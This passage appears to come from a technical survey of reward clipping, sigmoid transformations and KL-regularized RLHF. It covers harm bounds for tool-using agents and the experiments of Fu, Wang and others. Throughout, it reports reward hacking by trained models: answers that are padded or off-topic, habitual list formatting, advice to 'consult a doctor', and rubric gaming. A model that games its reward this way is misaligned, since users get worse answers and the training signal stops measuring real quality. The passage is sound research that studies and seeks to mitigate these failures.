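|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 × 10^(−7) | 17 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 9.1 × 10^(−13) | 310 | 1 million |
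| 40 | 8.3 × 10^(−25) | 108,000 | 1 trillion |

For a single response with the same reward and β = 1, the range bound would be 2.7. The base policy succeeds about a third of the time, so the pass/fail limit of 1/q would be about 3 at any β. Neither limit holds here, even though the total reward never exceeds 1. The reward function isn't the problem either, since it gives no reward to trajectories that end in the harm. Training encourages persistence, which is a sensible habit, but as a side effect the harm becomes more likely.

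#### A task of random length

A random task length can also remove the cap, even if every action has a predictable result. In Liu's main setting, a task ends with a fixed probability after each step, which is equivalent to discounting later rewards. The effective horizon H is the average number of steps.

Liu's example has one state and two actions that both lead back to it, with rewards of 1 and 0. The base policy chooses each action with equal probability. The optimal policy takes the rewarded action with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)), so a trajectory that takes it N times in a row has a density ratio of (2P)^N. With H = 100 and β = 100, P is only 50.25%. The ratio is 1.6 after 100 steps, but it reaches 147 after 1,000, far above exp(H/β), which is 2.7.

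Here the total reward has no ceiling, even though the reward at each step does. A hard limit on the number of steps would restore a finite bound. In the retry example, the total already has a ceiling of 1, so capping the total would not help.

#### The power law that remains

Liu proves a weaker guarantee that covers both random outcomes and random lengths. Let E be any event that depends on the trajectory, let P_ref(E) be its probability under the base policy, and let P*(E) be its probability under the optimal policy. Then

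P_ref(E) ≥ exp(−2.75·H/β) · P*(E)^(1 + 6H/β).

If the base policy causes a harm with probability p, the optimal policy therefore causes it with probability at most (p·exp(2.75·H/β))^(1/(1 + 6H/β)). The next table compares this with the deterministic bound for a one-in-a-million harm.

| H/β | Deterministic, fixed length | Random outcomes or length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000022 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000011 | 0.00021 |
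| 1 | 0.0000027 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.998 |

At H/β = 1, guaranteeing a harm rate below one in 1,000 would take a base rate below about 6 × 10^(−23).

The proof uses the inequality that earlier converted a Rényi divergence into a harm limit. Bad luck can add up on a single trajectory, but its variance over a whole task is limited, which keeps the Rényi divergence finite at an order slightly above 1. At H/β = 1 the order is 1.17. The limit is so weak because this is close to order 1, where the Rényi divergence equals the KL divergence.

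The constants in Liu's theorem are loose. Liu proves that some exponent of the form 1 + κH/β is necessary when β is at least H, but the proof gives a κ of only about 0.045, compared with 6 in the theorem. The worst case at H/β = 1 may therefore be far better than 0.21. In the retry example with ten failures, the harm rate rose from about one in a million to about 16 in a million, but nobody has yet proved a limit near that figure for tasks in general.

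Liu also gives a limit that doesn't depend on how rare the event is. If the base policy can reach S states, training makes the agent at most exp((2S − 1)H/β) times as likely to be in any given state and take any given action. With ten states and H/β = 1, that factor is about 180 million. A language-model agent's state includes everything it has read and written, so S is enormous and the limit is too loose to be useful.

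### What this means for agents that use tools

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) writes the objective for tool-using agents in the same form as for single responses, with the tools' results included in the output. But the formula for the tilt holds only if the same tool call in the same situation always returns the same result. A reproducible sandbox can satisfy this condition during training, but the bound doesn't extend to live tools that behave differently.

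Part of the guarantee still holds when tool results are random. If the total reward has a range of Δ, then given the same history, the optimal policy makes any particular next message at most exp(Δ/β) times as likely as the base policy does. This limits how much more likely the agent becomes to delete a file, for example, in a given situation. But training can also lead the agent into risky situations more often. Over T messages, the factors can multiply to exp(TΔ/β), which is about 485 million for 20 messages at β = 1 and Δ = 1. T counts the messages separated by tool results rather than tokens, because no outside randomness enters while the model is writing a message.

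GLM-5's agent training addresses some of the randomness. It excludes runs in which the sandbox crashed for reasons unrelated to the model, and it leaves the tools' output out of the loss. Both steps make the training signal less noisy, but they don't make a tool's results predictable. Because the agent objective has no KL term, Liu's power law doesn't apply to it either.

Agents that do train with a KL penalty can still be imperfectly optimized. Liu proves that the suboptimality identity also holds for multi-step tasks, with the KL divergence measured over whole trajectories. At H/β = 1, a policy whose objective value falls short of the optimum by 1% of H has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the optimal policy. If the optimal policy caused a harm in one of every 10,000 tasks, the suboptimal policy could cause it in one of every 270.

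## What information about quality does a bounded reward discard?

Clipping, sigmoids and ranks never place a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so a strictly increasing transformation doesn't affect it. The exponential tilt also depends on the gaps between scores, which every non-linear transformation changes.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second against the first, and of the third against the second, by exp(1/β). With a log-sigmoid and a reference of 1, the transformed rewards are −1.31, −0.69 and −0.31, so the gaps are 0.62 and 0.38. Changing β scales both gaps by the same factor and can't make them equal, so the two rewards have different optima. The log-sigmoid puts more of the optimization into avoiding the worst response than into reaching the best.

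Matrenok and colleagues show that this difference fades for quantile rewards as β shrinks. Strictly increasing functions of the quantile that stay finite at the top then all lead to nearly the same policy. A hard ceiling is not strictly increasing, so it creates ties that remain at every β. With a ceiling of 1, the second and third responses tie, and their relative odds stay the same as under the base policy.

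### How much reward lies above the ceiling

Any reward is the sum of a part below the ceiling c and a part above it:

r = min(r, c) + max(r − c, 0).

Training on the clipped reward ignores max(r − c, 0), the part of the reward above the cap c. The average of this part under a policy, E[max(r − c, 0)], is that policy's expected excess. Because the tilt of the clipped reward is the best policy for the clipped objective, switching to it from the tilt of the raw reward can lower the raw objective by at most the raw tilt's expected excess.

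The expected excess above the ceiling depends heavily on the policy. If the base policy's rewards have a standard normal distribution and the ceiling is at the 99th percentile, the expected excess is 0.0034 under the base policy. Under the raw tilt, it is 0.043 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.2. Developers who measured the excess only on base samples would underestimate its value at β = 0.2 about 800-fold.

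The excess is proxy reward, which may or may not reflect true quality. For example, suppose the base policy gives three responses with probabilities of 89%, 10% and 1%, and the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 4. The first two scores are correct. The third response might deserve its 4, or it might be a bad answer with a true quality of −2. The table gives the average true quality at β = 0.5.

| True quality of the third response | Base policy | Raw reward | Clipped at 2 |
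|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 3.60 | 1.90 |
| −2 | 0.18 | −1.35 | 1.43 |

A model trained on the raw score gives the third response 82% of the time, compared with 8% for one trained on the clipped score. Clipping loses 1.70 if the score is right and gains 2.77 if it is wrong, so it helps on average when the chance of an error is above 38%. The scores are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case applies.

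### What comparisons reveal about the best responses

An example from Wang and colleagues suggests that little of the extra reward a bound removes is trustworthy. It compares a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by ten, while training on the log-sigmoid of the reward multiplies them by only 1.01.

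Comparisons with the reference give very little evidence for the tenfold shift. A response that beats the reference 99.9% of the time is only 1.009 times as likely to win each comparison as one that wins 99% of the time, so it would take about 255 straight wins to accumulate evidence of 10 to 1. In the middle of the scale, between responses that win 50% and 91% of the time, four straight wins are enough for the same reward gap.

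The argument is weaker if raters compare the two good responses directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 2.3 means that raters prefer the better one 91% of the time, which a few dozen comparisons would reveal. Wang and colleagues suggest that a person would see little difference between the two, so they are in effect doubting that the model holds so far above the reference. That doubt is plausible for scores extrapolated from comparisons with much weaker responses, but less so when the data include many comparisons between strong ones.

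### When the differences at the top matter

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make the opposite case: under strong optimization, the reward model's accuracy among the best responses largely determines the outcome. They describe each response by its true quantile, t, among base responses, and suppose that the reward model rearranges these quantiles by some function f without changing their overall distribution. The KL divergence of the tilt then depends only on β, and its average true quantile is

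∫ f⁻¹(v)·exp(v/β) dv / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)), with v running from 0 to 1.

The exponential gives nearly all the weight to responses the reward model ranks near the top. The next table applies the formula to three reward models and adds a clipped reward for comparison.

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | As β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every response correctly | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reverses the order of the top 10% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
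| Reverses everything except the top 10% | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Clipped at the 90th percentile | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Training at β = 0.01 gives almost perfect results even if the reward model ranks the bottom 90% of responses in reverse order, because training hardly uses that part of the ranking. The clipped reward gives the same result whether the order within the top tenth is right or reversed. Under very strong optimization, the ceiling therefore improves average quality only if the top-ranked response is worse than a typical response in the top tenth. A reward model that is merely noisy within the top tenth would do better without the ceiling.

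Clipping discards the most when excellent responses are rare. Suppose one in 100 base responses reaches the reward ceiling, but only one in 10,000 is a complete proof. Training on the clipped reward can't raise the share of complete proofs above 1% at any β, even if the reward model scores them perfectly before clipping.

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument on rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, so it lies between 0 and 1. A great answer can easily tie with an excellent one. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged true quality. On pairs of responses from a weaker model, the initial rubrics agreed with the judge 66.2% of the time. On pairs from a stronger model, agreement fell to 40.3%, partly because ties counted as errors.

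They then showed GPT-4.1 pairs of top-scoring answers and had it add criteria that would separate them. In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms were tied until it added a criterion for recommending urgent imaging. After four rounds with strong answers, agreement on the high-scoring pairs rose to 49.2%. Drawing the answers from a more varied set of models gave slightly lower agreement, 47.9%, but the best training results. The model trained this way had a win rate of 34.4% on medical questions, compared with 21.7% for the initial rubrics.

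The reward stayed between 0 and 1 throughout, so a bounded reward can still separate the best responses if it leaves them room below the maximum. But all differences in reward have to fit inside the range, which limits how strongly training can favour the best answer at a given β. The results also depend on a judge that has the same blind spots as the rubrics' author.

### The same comparisons, different optima

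The information a transformation discards also depends on where the scores fall relative to its reference or ceiling. Bradley–Terry data determine the scores on each prompt only up to an additive constant, so when the reference or ceiling is fixed, the arbitrary choice of constant can change which information is lost.

Suppose two responses have rewards of 0 and 2, so the better one wins 88% of comparisons. Adding −5 or 5 to both rewards doesn't change this win rate. The table shows the factor by which training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response. The sigmoids' reference is fixed at 0 and the clipping ceiling at 2.

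| Shift | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Centred sigmoid | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 490 million | 320 million | 1.5 | 490 million |
| 0 | 490 million | 288 | 45 | 490 million |
| 5 | 490 million | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1 |

Shifting two responses' scores by the same amount changes nothing a rater could detect, but it determines whether the log-sigmoid leaves a large or negligible difference between them. The centred sigmoid flattens scores at both ends, so a large shift in either direction makes the difference negligible.

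Subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt cancels the shift. When Wang and colleagues replaced their prompt-specific reference with a constant of 0, the log-sigmoid did worse on helpfulness than the raw reward. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts.

The reference reward determines which differences in quality still affect training. If it is too low, ordinary responses already lie on the flat part of the curve and training stops improving them. Setting it too high puts almost every response on the straight part, where the transformation has little effect. Wang and colleagues recommend using the reward of a good response that the model can achieve, within the range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful.

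#### Ranks on prompts where little is at stake

Quantile rewards need no reference, and Matrenok and colleagues point out that they make values of β comparable across domains with different reward scales. However, they spread base responses as widely on a prompt where all the responses are about equally good as on one where quality varies a lot.

Suppose base rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 0.01 on another. A response at the 95th percentile would beat the median response 96% of the time on the first prompt, but only 50.4% of the time on the second. The quantile gap between the two responses is 0.45 on both prompts, so training on quantiles at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-ranked response relative to the median one by 90 in both cases. Training on the raw reward would multiply those odds by only 1.18 on the second prompt.

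The KL formula in *Chasing the Tail* implies that exactly tilting the base policy by a quantile reward at β = 0.1 moves it by 1.3 nats on every prompt. When a prompt's possible responses are all equally good, that entire shift comes from noise or from irrelevant features that raise the reward model's score, such as length.

Ranks can also shrink a difference that matters. If only the top 0.1% of base responses are correct, a correct answer's quantile exceeds that of the best wrong answer by at most 0.001. Even at β = 0.01, training then multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by at most 1.11.

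### Trading one property against another

When developers combine several rewards, applying a monotone transformation to each one can change how the combined reward ranks responses. In Wang and colleagues' example, one response wins 90% of comparisons on each of two properties, and another wins 45% on one and 99% on the other. Their summed raw rewards are equal, so training on that sum leaves their relative probability unchanged. Training on summed log-sigmoids at β = 1 raises the first response's probability relative to the second by a factor of 1.8, the ratio of their chances of being good on both properties (0.81 and 0.4455).

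Those chances assume that the two judgements are independent, which can't be checked from the separate rewards. In this example, the conclusion holds however the judgements are related. The first response is good on both properties between 80% and 90% of the time, and the second between 44% and 45%, so the first is at least 1.78 times as likely to be good on both.

Preventing strength on one property from offsetting weakness on another makes sense for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a dangerous answer shouldn't score well however helpful it is. It makes less sense for properties such as brevity and detail, because users may reasonably want a lot of one and little of the other. The references also act as weights, because lowering the reference for one property makes that reward flatten sooner, which shifts the optimization towards the others.

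### When users disagree

Some information about quality is missing from the comparisons before anyone transforms the reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(λ(u(x) − u(y))). The paper writes λ as β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. A larger λ means users more reliably choose the response with higher utility.

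*Distortion of AI Alignment* constructs a case in which comparisons hide a large difference in average utility. Suppose λ = 10 and 4.8% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other users value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every response then wins half of its comparisons, so a reward model fitted to these comparisons gives all responses the same score. But A's average utility is five times that of any other response. No transformation of the scores can recover this difference, because the comparisons don't show how strongly the minority prefers A.

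Distortion measures such losses as the worst-case ratio of achievable to achieved average utility. At a distortion of 5, users may get a fifth of the average utility that was possible. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion much below λ/2 when λ is large. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that more reliable choices reveal less about how strong a preference is.

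RLHF can do far worse than λ/2 if the preference data and the base policy cover different responses. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response C that the base policy almost never gives. The reward model then scores A and B mainly by how they compare with C, and it can rank A and B in the wrong order. The KL penalty keeps the policy from moving to C, so training can only shift it between A and B, and may favour the one whose average utility is lower by a factor exponential in λ.

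In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICLR 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse RLHF with reward clipping in this setting and attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the preference data and the base policy, not to RLHF itself. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows in proportion to λB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the log density ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, the distortion is proportional to λ, which is the best possible up to a constant.

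B is a logarithm, so it grows slowly. A 1,000-fold mismatch gives 6.9, and a million-fold mismatch gives 13.8. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Because the loss grows with the mismatch, developers who clip rewards have a reason to collect comparisons on the base policy's own responses. The theorem shows that clipping is compatible with good average utility, but not that clipping is what prevents the exponential loss. It also concerns averages over users, so a policy with low distortion can still serve a small group badly.

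### Errors below the ceiling

A bound limits the size of an error but doesn't correct it. If a bad answer scores 0.9 and a good one scores 0.6, a ceiling of 1 changes neither score, and training at β = 0.1 still multiplies the odds of the bad answer over the good one by about 20.

Many bad answers can also score close to the maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses rewards between 0 and 1 and models the share of base responses within a distance g of the maximum as g^(1/κ). It calls the reward heavy-tailed when κ is large, meaning that many responses score near the maximum. In this model, 40% of base responses score above 0.99 when κ = 5, 1% do when κ = 1, and only one in ten billion does when κ = 0.2.

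When many responses score near the top, strong selection depends on tiny differences in score, and the reward model's errors easily outweigh any difference in quality. Hsu and colleagues recommend a chi-squared penalty for such prompts because it weights responses roughly in proportion to their reward instead of exponentially. When high scores are very rare, they favour the KL penalty because its exponential weighting is better at finding the few excellent responses. Their method estimates κ for each prompt from the highest sampled scores and chooses a penalty between the two.

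The tests involved selecting among up to 1,024 responses to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With best-of-n selection, accuracy typically rose and then fell as n grew, although the proxy reward kept rising. The chi-squared version avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive method also avoided the fall and reached a higher peak accuracy than the chi-squared version. Its estimates of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

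This decline is consistent with the cap on density ratios. Best-of-1,024 can make a response at most 1,024 times as likely, but wrong answers are common to begin with. An error that appears in 5% of base responses needs only a 20-fold increase to appear in all of them.

Rubrics have the same weakness despite their explicit criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same reward as a reminder to stay hydrated, which is far easier to produce. It also reports an experiment that altered a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward considerably, and recommending an unwarranted high-risk test did not lower it, because no criterion forbade doing so.

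*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar imbalance in 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. During training, the share of these criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria for avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, though the analysis doesn't establish that the imbalance caused this. Most criteria were still unmet, so the average response scored far below the reward's maximum, and lowering that maximum would have done little to remove the incentive to include more content.

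## How do these transformations change training and reward hacking?

The comparisons so far are between exact optima, but a real run takes a limited number of steps, and at each step the model learns only from differences in reward. Where a transformed reward is nearly flat, those differences almost vanish and learning slows. This can waste training time, but it can also protect against reward hacking, because the flat part usually covers the scores where the reward model is least reliable.

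### Flat rewards teach slowly

Suppose the model had a separate adjustable number, or logit, for every response, and the softmax function turned these logits into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, following the gradient of the average reward would change the logit of response y at the rate

π(y) · (u(y) − average of u under π).

If all the likely responses have nearly the same transformed reward, every rate is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The table shows how much of a small difference in raw score remains after each transformation. The clipping ceiling is 1 point above the reference reward.

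| Score relative to the reference | Log-sigmoid | Centred sigmoid | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |

The log-sigmoid keeps almost its full slope for poor responses, while the centred sigmoid is as flat 5 points below the reference as it is 5 points above.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that low reward variance slows training. Let V be the variance of the rewards for the initial policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Gradient training needs at least a constant times V^(−1/3) to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, where the constant depends on the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and the network. The same limit applies to true quality, since the model can't improve by any measure while its response probabilities hardly change.

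The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient vanishes as the reward variance does. The theorem adds that the higher derivatives vanish too, which rules out a gradient that is tiny at first but then grows quickly.

For example, suppose the base policy's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the reference is at their mean, the centred sigmoid gives a reward variance of 0.043. If the reference is 5 points below the mean, the variance is about 250 times smaller and the minimum training time is about six times longer. The actual slowdown could be greater, because the theorem gives only a lower limit on training time.

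A second theorem shows that, for a policy with separate logits, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that gets almost every ranking wrong. Training is slow when the accurate model ranks the probable responses correctly but gives them nearly equal rewards. A badly placed sigmoid also makes these rewards nearly equal while preserving their order.

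The paper's main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five proxy reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the language model's own responses. The sixth proxy was the true reward, compressed so that responses kept the same ranking but their scores were closer together. All were normalized to a common scale.

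| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the model | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy, no pairs from the model | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), one proxy even worked better than the true reward. The gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. These correlations cover only about half a dozen reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. In longer runs with a proxy, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

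Shrinking all rewards equally is easy to undo by raising the learning rate or normalizing, and many training programs normalize automatically. Differences in shrinkage between prompts remain, so a saturated prompt contributes less to each update than an unsaturated one, and the KL penalty weighs more heavily against its reward.

### Bounded rewards and the critic

PPO trains a critic, or value network, alongside the policy to predict how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn. The difference between the actual and predicted reward, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces each token. The critic learns by minimizing squared errors, so if it predicts 0 and the response scores 50, that response adds 2,500 to the loss. If the reward and prediction are both between 0 and 1, the response adds at most 1.

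Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was much steadier with the centred sigmoid than with raw rewards. They argue that large rewards make the critic inaccurate, which makes the advantages erratic and the policy updates too aggressive. They also prove that if the reward and penalty at each token stay between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.999, the value in their experiments, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A better and more direct argument is that any quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the final reward alone can contribute no more than that.

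Centring also starts training where the sigmoid is steepest, which is at zero. The policy starts as a copy of the base policy, so its responses initially score about the same as the reference responses, and r − r_ref is near zero. If the raw scores average 5 and no reference is subtracted, the slope at the start of training is 38 times smaller than at zero.

In the tests by Fu and colleagues, centred versions of the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent consistently had higher win rates than uncentred ones.

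The shifted sigmoid shows that bounding the reward is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Its slope is only 0.0004 at the reference and reaches 0.75 three points above it. The model improved slowly until its scores reached the steep part, then the reward rose abruptly and saturated, and reward hacking followed. The ordinary centred sigmoid has the same bound, so the difference in results must come from where each function is steep.

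### Nine ways of training the same model

The fullest comparison of transformed rewards is also by Fu and colleagues. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used the result as the base policy. They then trained a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. Finally, they ran PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005.

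The experiments compared the raw reward with eight alternatives. Five transform the score, and three change the reward model itself. Of the three, WARM averages the weights of five reward models, ODIN separates length from quality and discards the length part, and the last penalizes large scores when fitting the reward model. The table shows results after one epoch, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rate is measured against the base policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 and adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

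| Training reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no reward training | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to a running interval | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Scaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
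| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Penalty on large scores | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |

The collapsed models produced strings of impressive-sounding words, very long answers, or text on the right topic that didn't answer the question. In an example from a second dataset, a user asked how the costs of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compared, and the model praised Caribbean beaches at length without mentioning prices.

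The failures of standardization and the running interval fit the earlier analysis, since neither sets a fixed ceiling. A fixed ceiling worked better, and lowering it reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate, much as raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 did with raw rewards.

The success of min–max scaling is more surprising. At any moment it is a linear function of the raw score, like standardization, so it should act like a change of β. It probably differs from standardization in how much it changes β. If the scores so far span 20 points and have a standard deviation of 2, standardization at β = 0.005 has the same optimum as raw rewards at β = 0.01, while min–max scaling at β = 0.005 matches raw rewards at β = 0.1. An extreme new score also stretches the span, which weakens the reward for everything else.

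All nine runs used the same coefficient, but the transformations differ in how strongly they push the policy at a given coefficient. Near the reference, the centred sigmoid at β = 0.005 pushes only as hard as the raw reward at β = 0.02. Some of the sigmoid's advantage may therefore come from milder optimization, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of the bound.

The win rates are also from the end of the epoch, and raw-reward training passed through better checkpoints before it collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the centred sigmoid adds little to the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the exact point at which developers stop training matters less. When Fu and colleagues extended the three best runs to a second epoch, the win rates of min–max scaling and WARM declined, while the centred sigmoid's stayed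 high.

The reward model's implied probability that a response beats the reference matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, then diverged from it. That probability corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. The sigmoid therefore keeps rewarding higher scores well after they stop being informative. A ceiling near 1.4 points above the reference would remove that incentive, but it would also treat all responses above it alike.

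### Other models and training algorithms

Fu and colleagues compared the raw reward with the centred sigmoid on four models. They used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogue preferences, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO and the raw reward, Gemma2-9B began to show reward hacking after about 1,500 steps, and its win rate later fell to zero. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed, and Gemma2-2B declined gradually. The centred sigmoid prevented all three failures. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward, and its results were similar under both.

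Training the two Gemma models with advantage actor–critic (A2C), an older algorithm that also uses a critic, gave similar results. The smaller model ended with a win rate of 40% on raw rewards and about 74% with the centred sigmoid. The larger model's win rate fell from about 50% to zero on raw rewards. For Llama and Qwen, training was stable with both rewards, but neither did especially well.

The benefit was much smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and fell less with the centred sigmoid, ending near 62%. On Qwen, the raw reward finished slightly higher, at 84% compared with 81%. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the benefit comes from stabilizing the critic. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores much of the contrast that the sigmoid removes.

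DPO, which trains without a reward model, was often competitive. It reached about 74% on Llama, well above either GRPO run, so a bounded reward isn't necessarily the best choice for this kind of data.

Two authors also compared 200 pairs of responses from the PPO runs with the centred sigmoid. They preferred the trained model in 70.0% and 71.5% of the pairs, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano, an automated judge, and agreed with each other on 78%. This check didn't include the raw-reward models.

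### Does the log-sigmoid prevent reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues had reported much better results for the log-sigmoid in 2024. They trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using reward models with 220 million parameters. For each reward, they varied the KL coefficient and ran PPO for 20,000 steps, which was enough for convergence. When they compared policies at equal KL divergence from the base policy, those trained with the log-sigmoid did better at every level, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model.

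At similar KL divergences, log-sigmoid training produced fewer responses with very low scores, and fewer with very high ones, than raw-reward training. Raw-reward training taught the model to format its answers as lists and to tell users to consult a doctor or therapist, because the reward models gave higher scores to responses that did so. Both habits were much less common with the log-sigmoid.

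When models were trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, a response counted as a win only if it beat the base policy's median on both. Summing log-sigmoid-transformed rewards again worked better than summing raw rewards. The advantage appeared even at low KL divergence, where there was little reward hacking, so there it came mainly from balancing the two properties. At high divergence, the models trained on raw rewards got worse and the gap widened.

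The two studies disagree less than the table suggests. Both found that the log-sigmoid was far better than the raw reward. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the win rate was 47.6% with the log-sigmoid and 0.1% with the raw reward. Without the length adjustment, the log-sigmoid model's win rate was 53.8%, and its MT-Bench score was above the base policy's. But its proxy reward kept rising as its win rate fell during the epoch, so the log-sigmoid slowed reward hacking without stopping it.

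The remaining difference is most likely due to the strength of optimization. The smallest coefficient Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness was 0.020, four times the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence also removes any advantage that one reward gets from moving the policy less.

The position of the reference probably matters too. Above a shared reference, the two sigmoids behave almost identically. From 2 to 5 points above it, the log-sigmoid rises by 0.120 and the centred sigmoid by 0.113. But Fu and colleagues placed the log-sigmoid's reference at the 85th percentile and used ordinary base responses as references for the centred sigmoid. If base scores have a standard deviation of 1, the log-sigmoid then rises by 0.305 between responses 2 and 5 points above the median. At the same coefficient, this gives 2.7 times as much incentive to pursue very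 high scores as a centred sigmoid with its reference at the median. Nobody seems to have trained both functions with the same reference and compared them at equal divergence.

Errors in estimating the reference seem less important. Wang and colleagues trained predictors on 64 sampled responses per prompt, while Fu and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to their reference rewards. With ten samples, Fu and colleagues' default for the centred sigmoid, a fitted 85th percentile would typically be off by 0.4 standard deviations. This error would make the reward noisier from prompt to prompt but wouldn't consistently favour very high scores.

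The log-sigmoid could also hurt PPO because it has no lower bound. A response 20 points below the reference gets a reward of −20, which can disturb the critic much as a very high raw reward does.

The two studies also used different judges. Wang and colleagues evaluated answers with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the small ones, so it may share their mistakes. They also reported plain win rates, which can favour longer answers, while the later study's 47.6% is adjusted for length. In that later study, the log-sigmoid model's answers were 73% longer than the base policy's. Training length doesn't explain the disagreement, since the more favourable study trained its models to convergence.

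### Earlier clipping experiments and more recent tests

The 2023 experiments behind PPO-max, which standardizes and clips rewards using the history of the run, had already suggested that clipping stabilizes training only temporarily. In a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did not change the pattern of collapse. Standardizing and then clipping rewards kept training stable throughout the test. But even with a narrow clipping range of ±0.3, the KL divergence and other warning signs kept rising, which suggested that the model would collapse if training continued.

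Looser clipping ranges led to higher rewards late in training but did not guarantee better answers in human evaluation. Of the constraints tested, only penalties on KL divergence or on the policy's entropy gave lasting stability. The final recipe therefore combined loose clipping with a KL penalty, and it stayed stable for 10,000 steps. This agrees with the failure of the running interval at a penalty coefficient of 0.005, which was too weak to compensate.

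*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) independently tests the centred sigmoid as one of the baselines for a different method, which replaces training samples that push the model in unusual directions. All the methods used GRPO on two Qwen3 models. The dialogue scores are a judge's ratings from 0 to 1.

| Task and model | Raw reward | Centred sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.849 |
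| Dialogue, 4 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| Mathematics, 1.7 billion parameters | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 54.8 | 55.0 |

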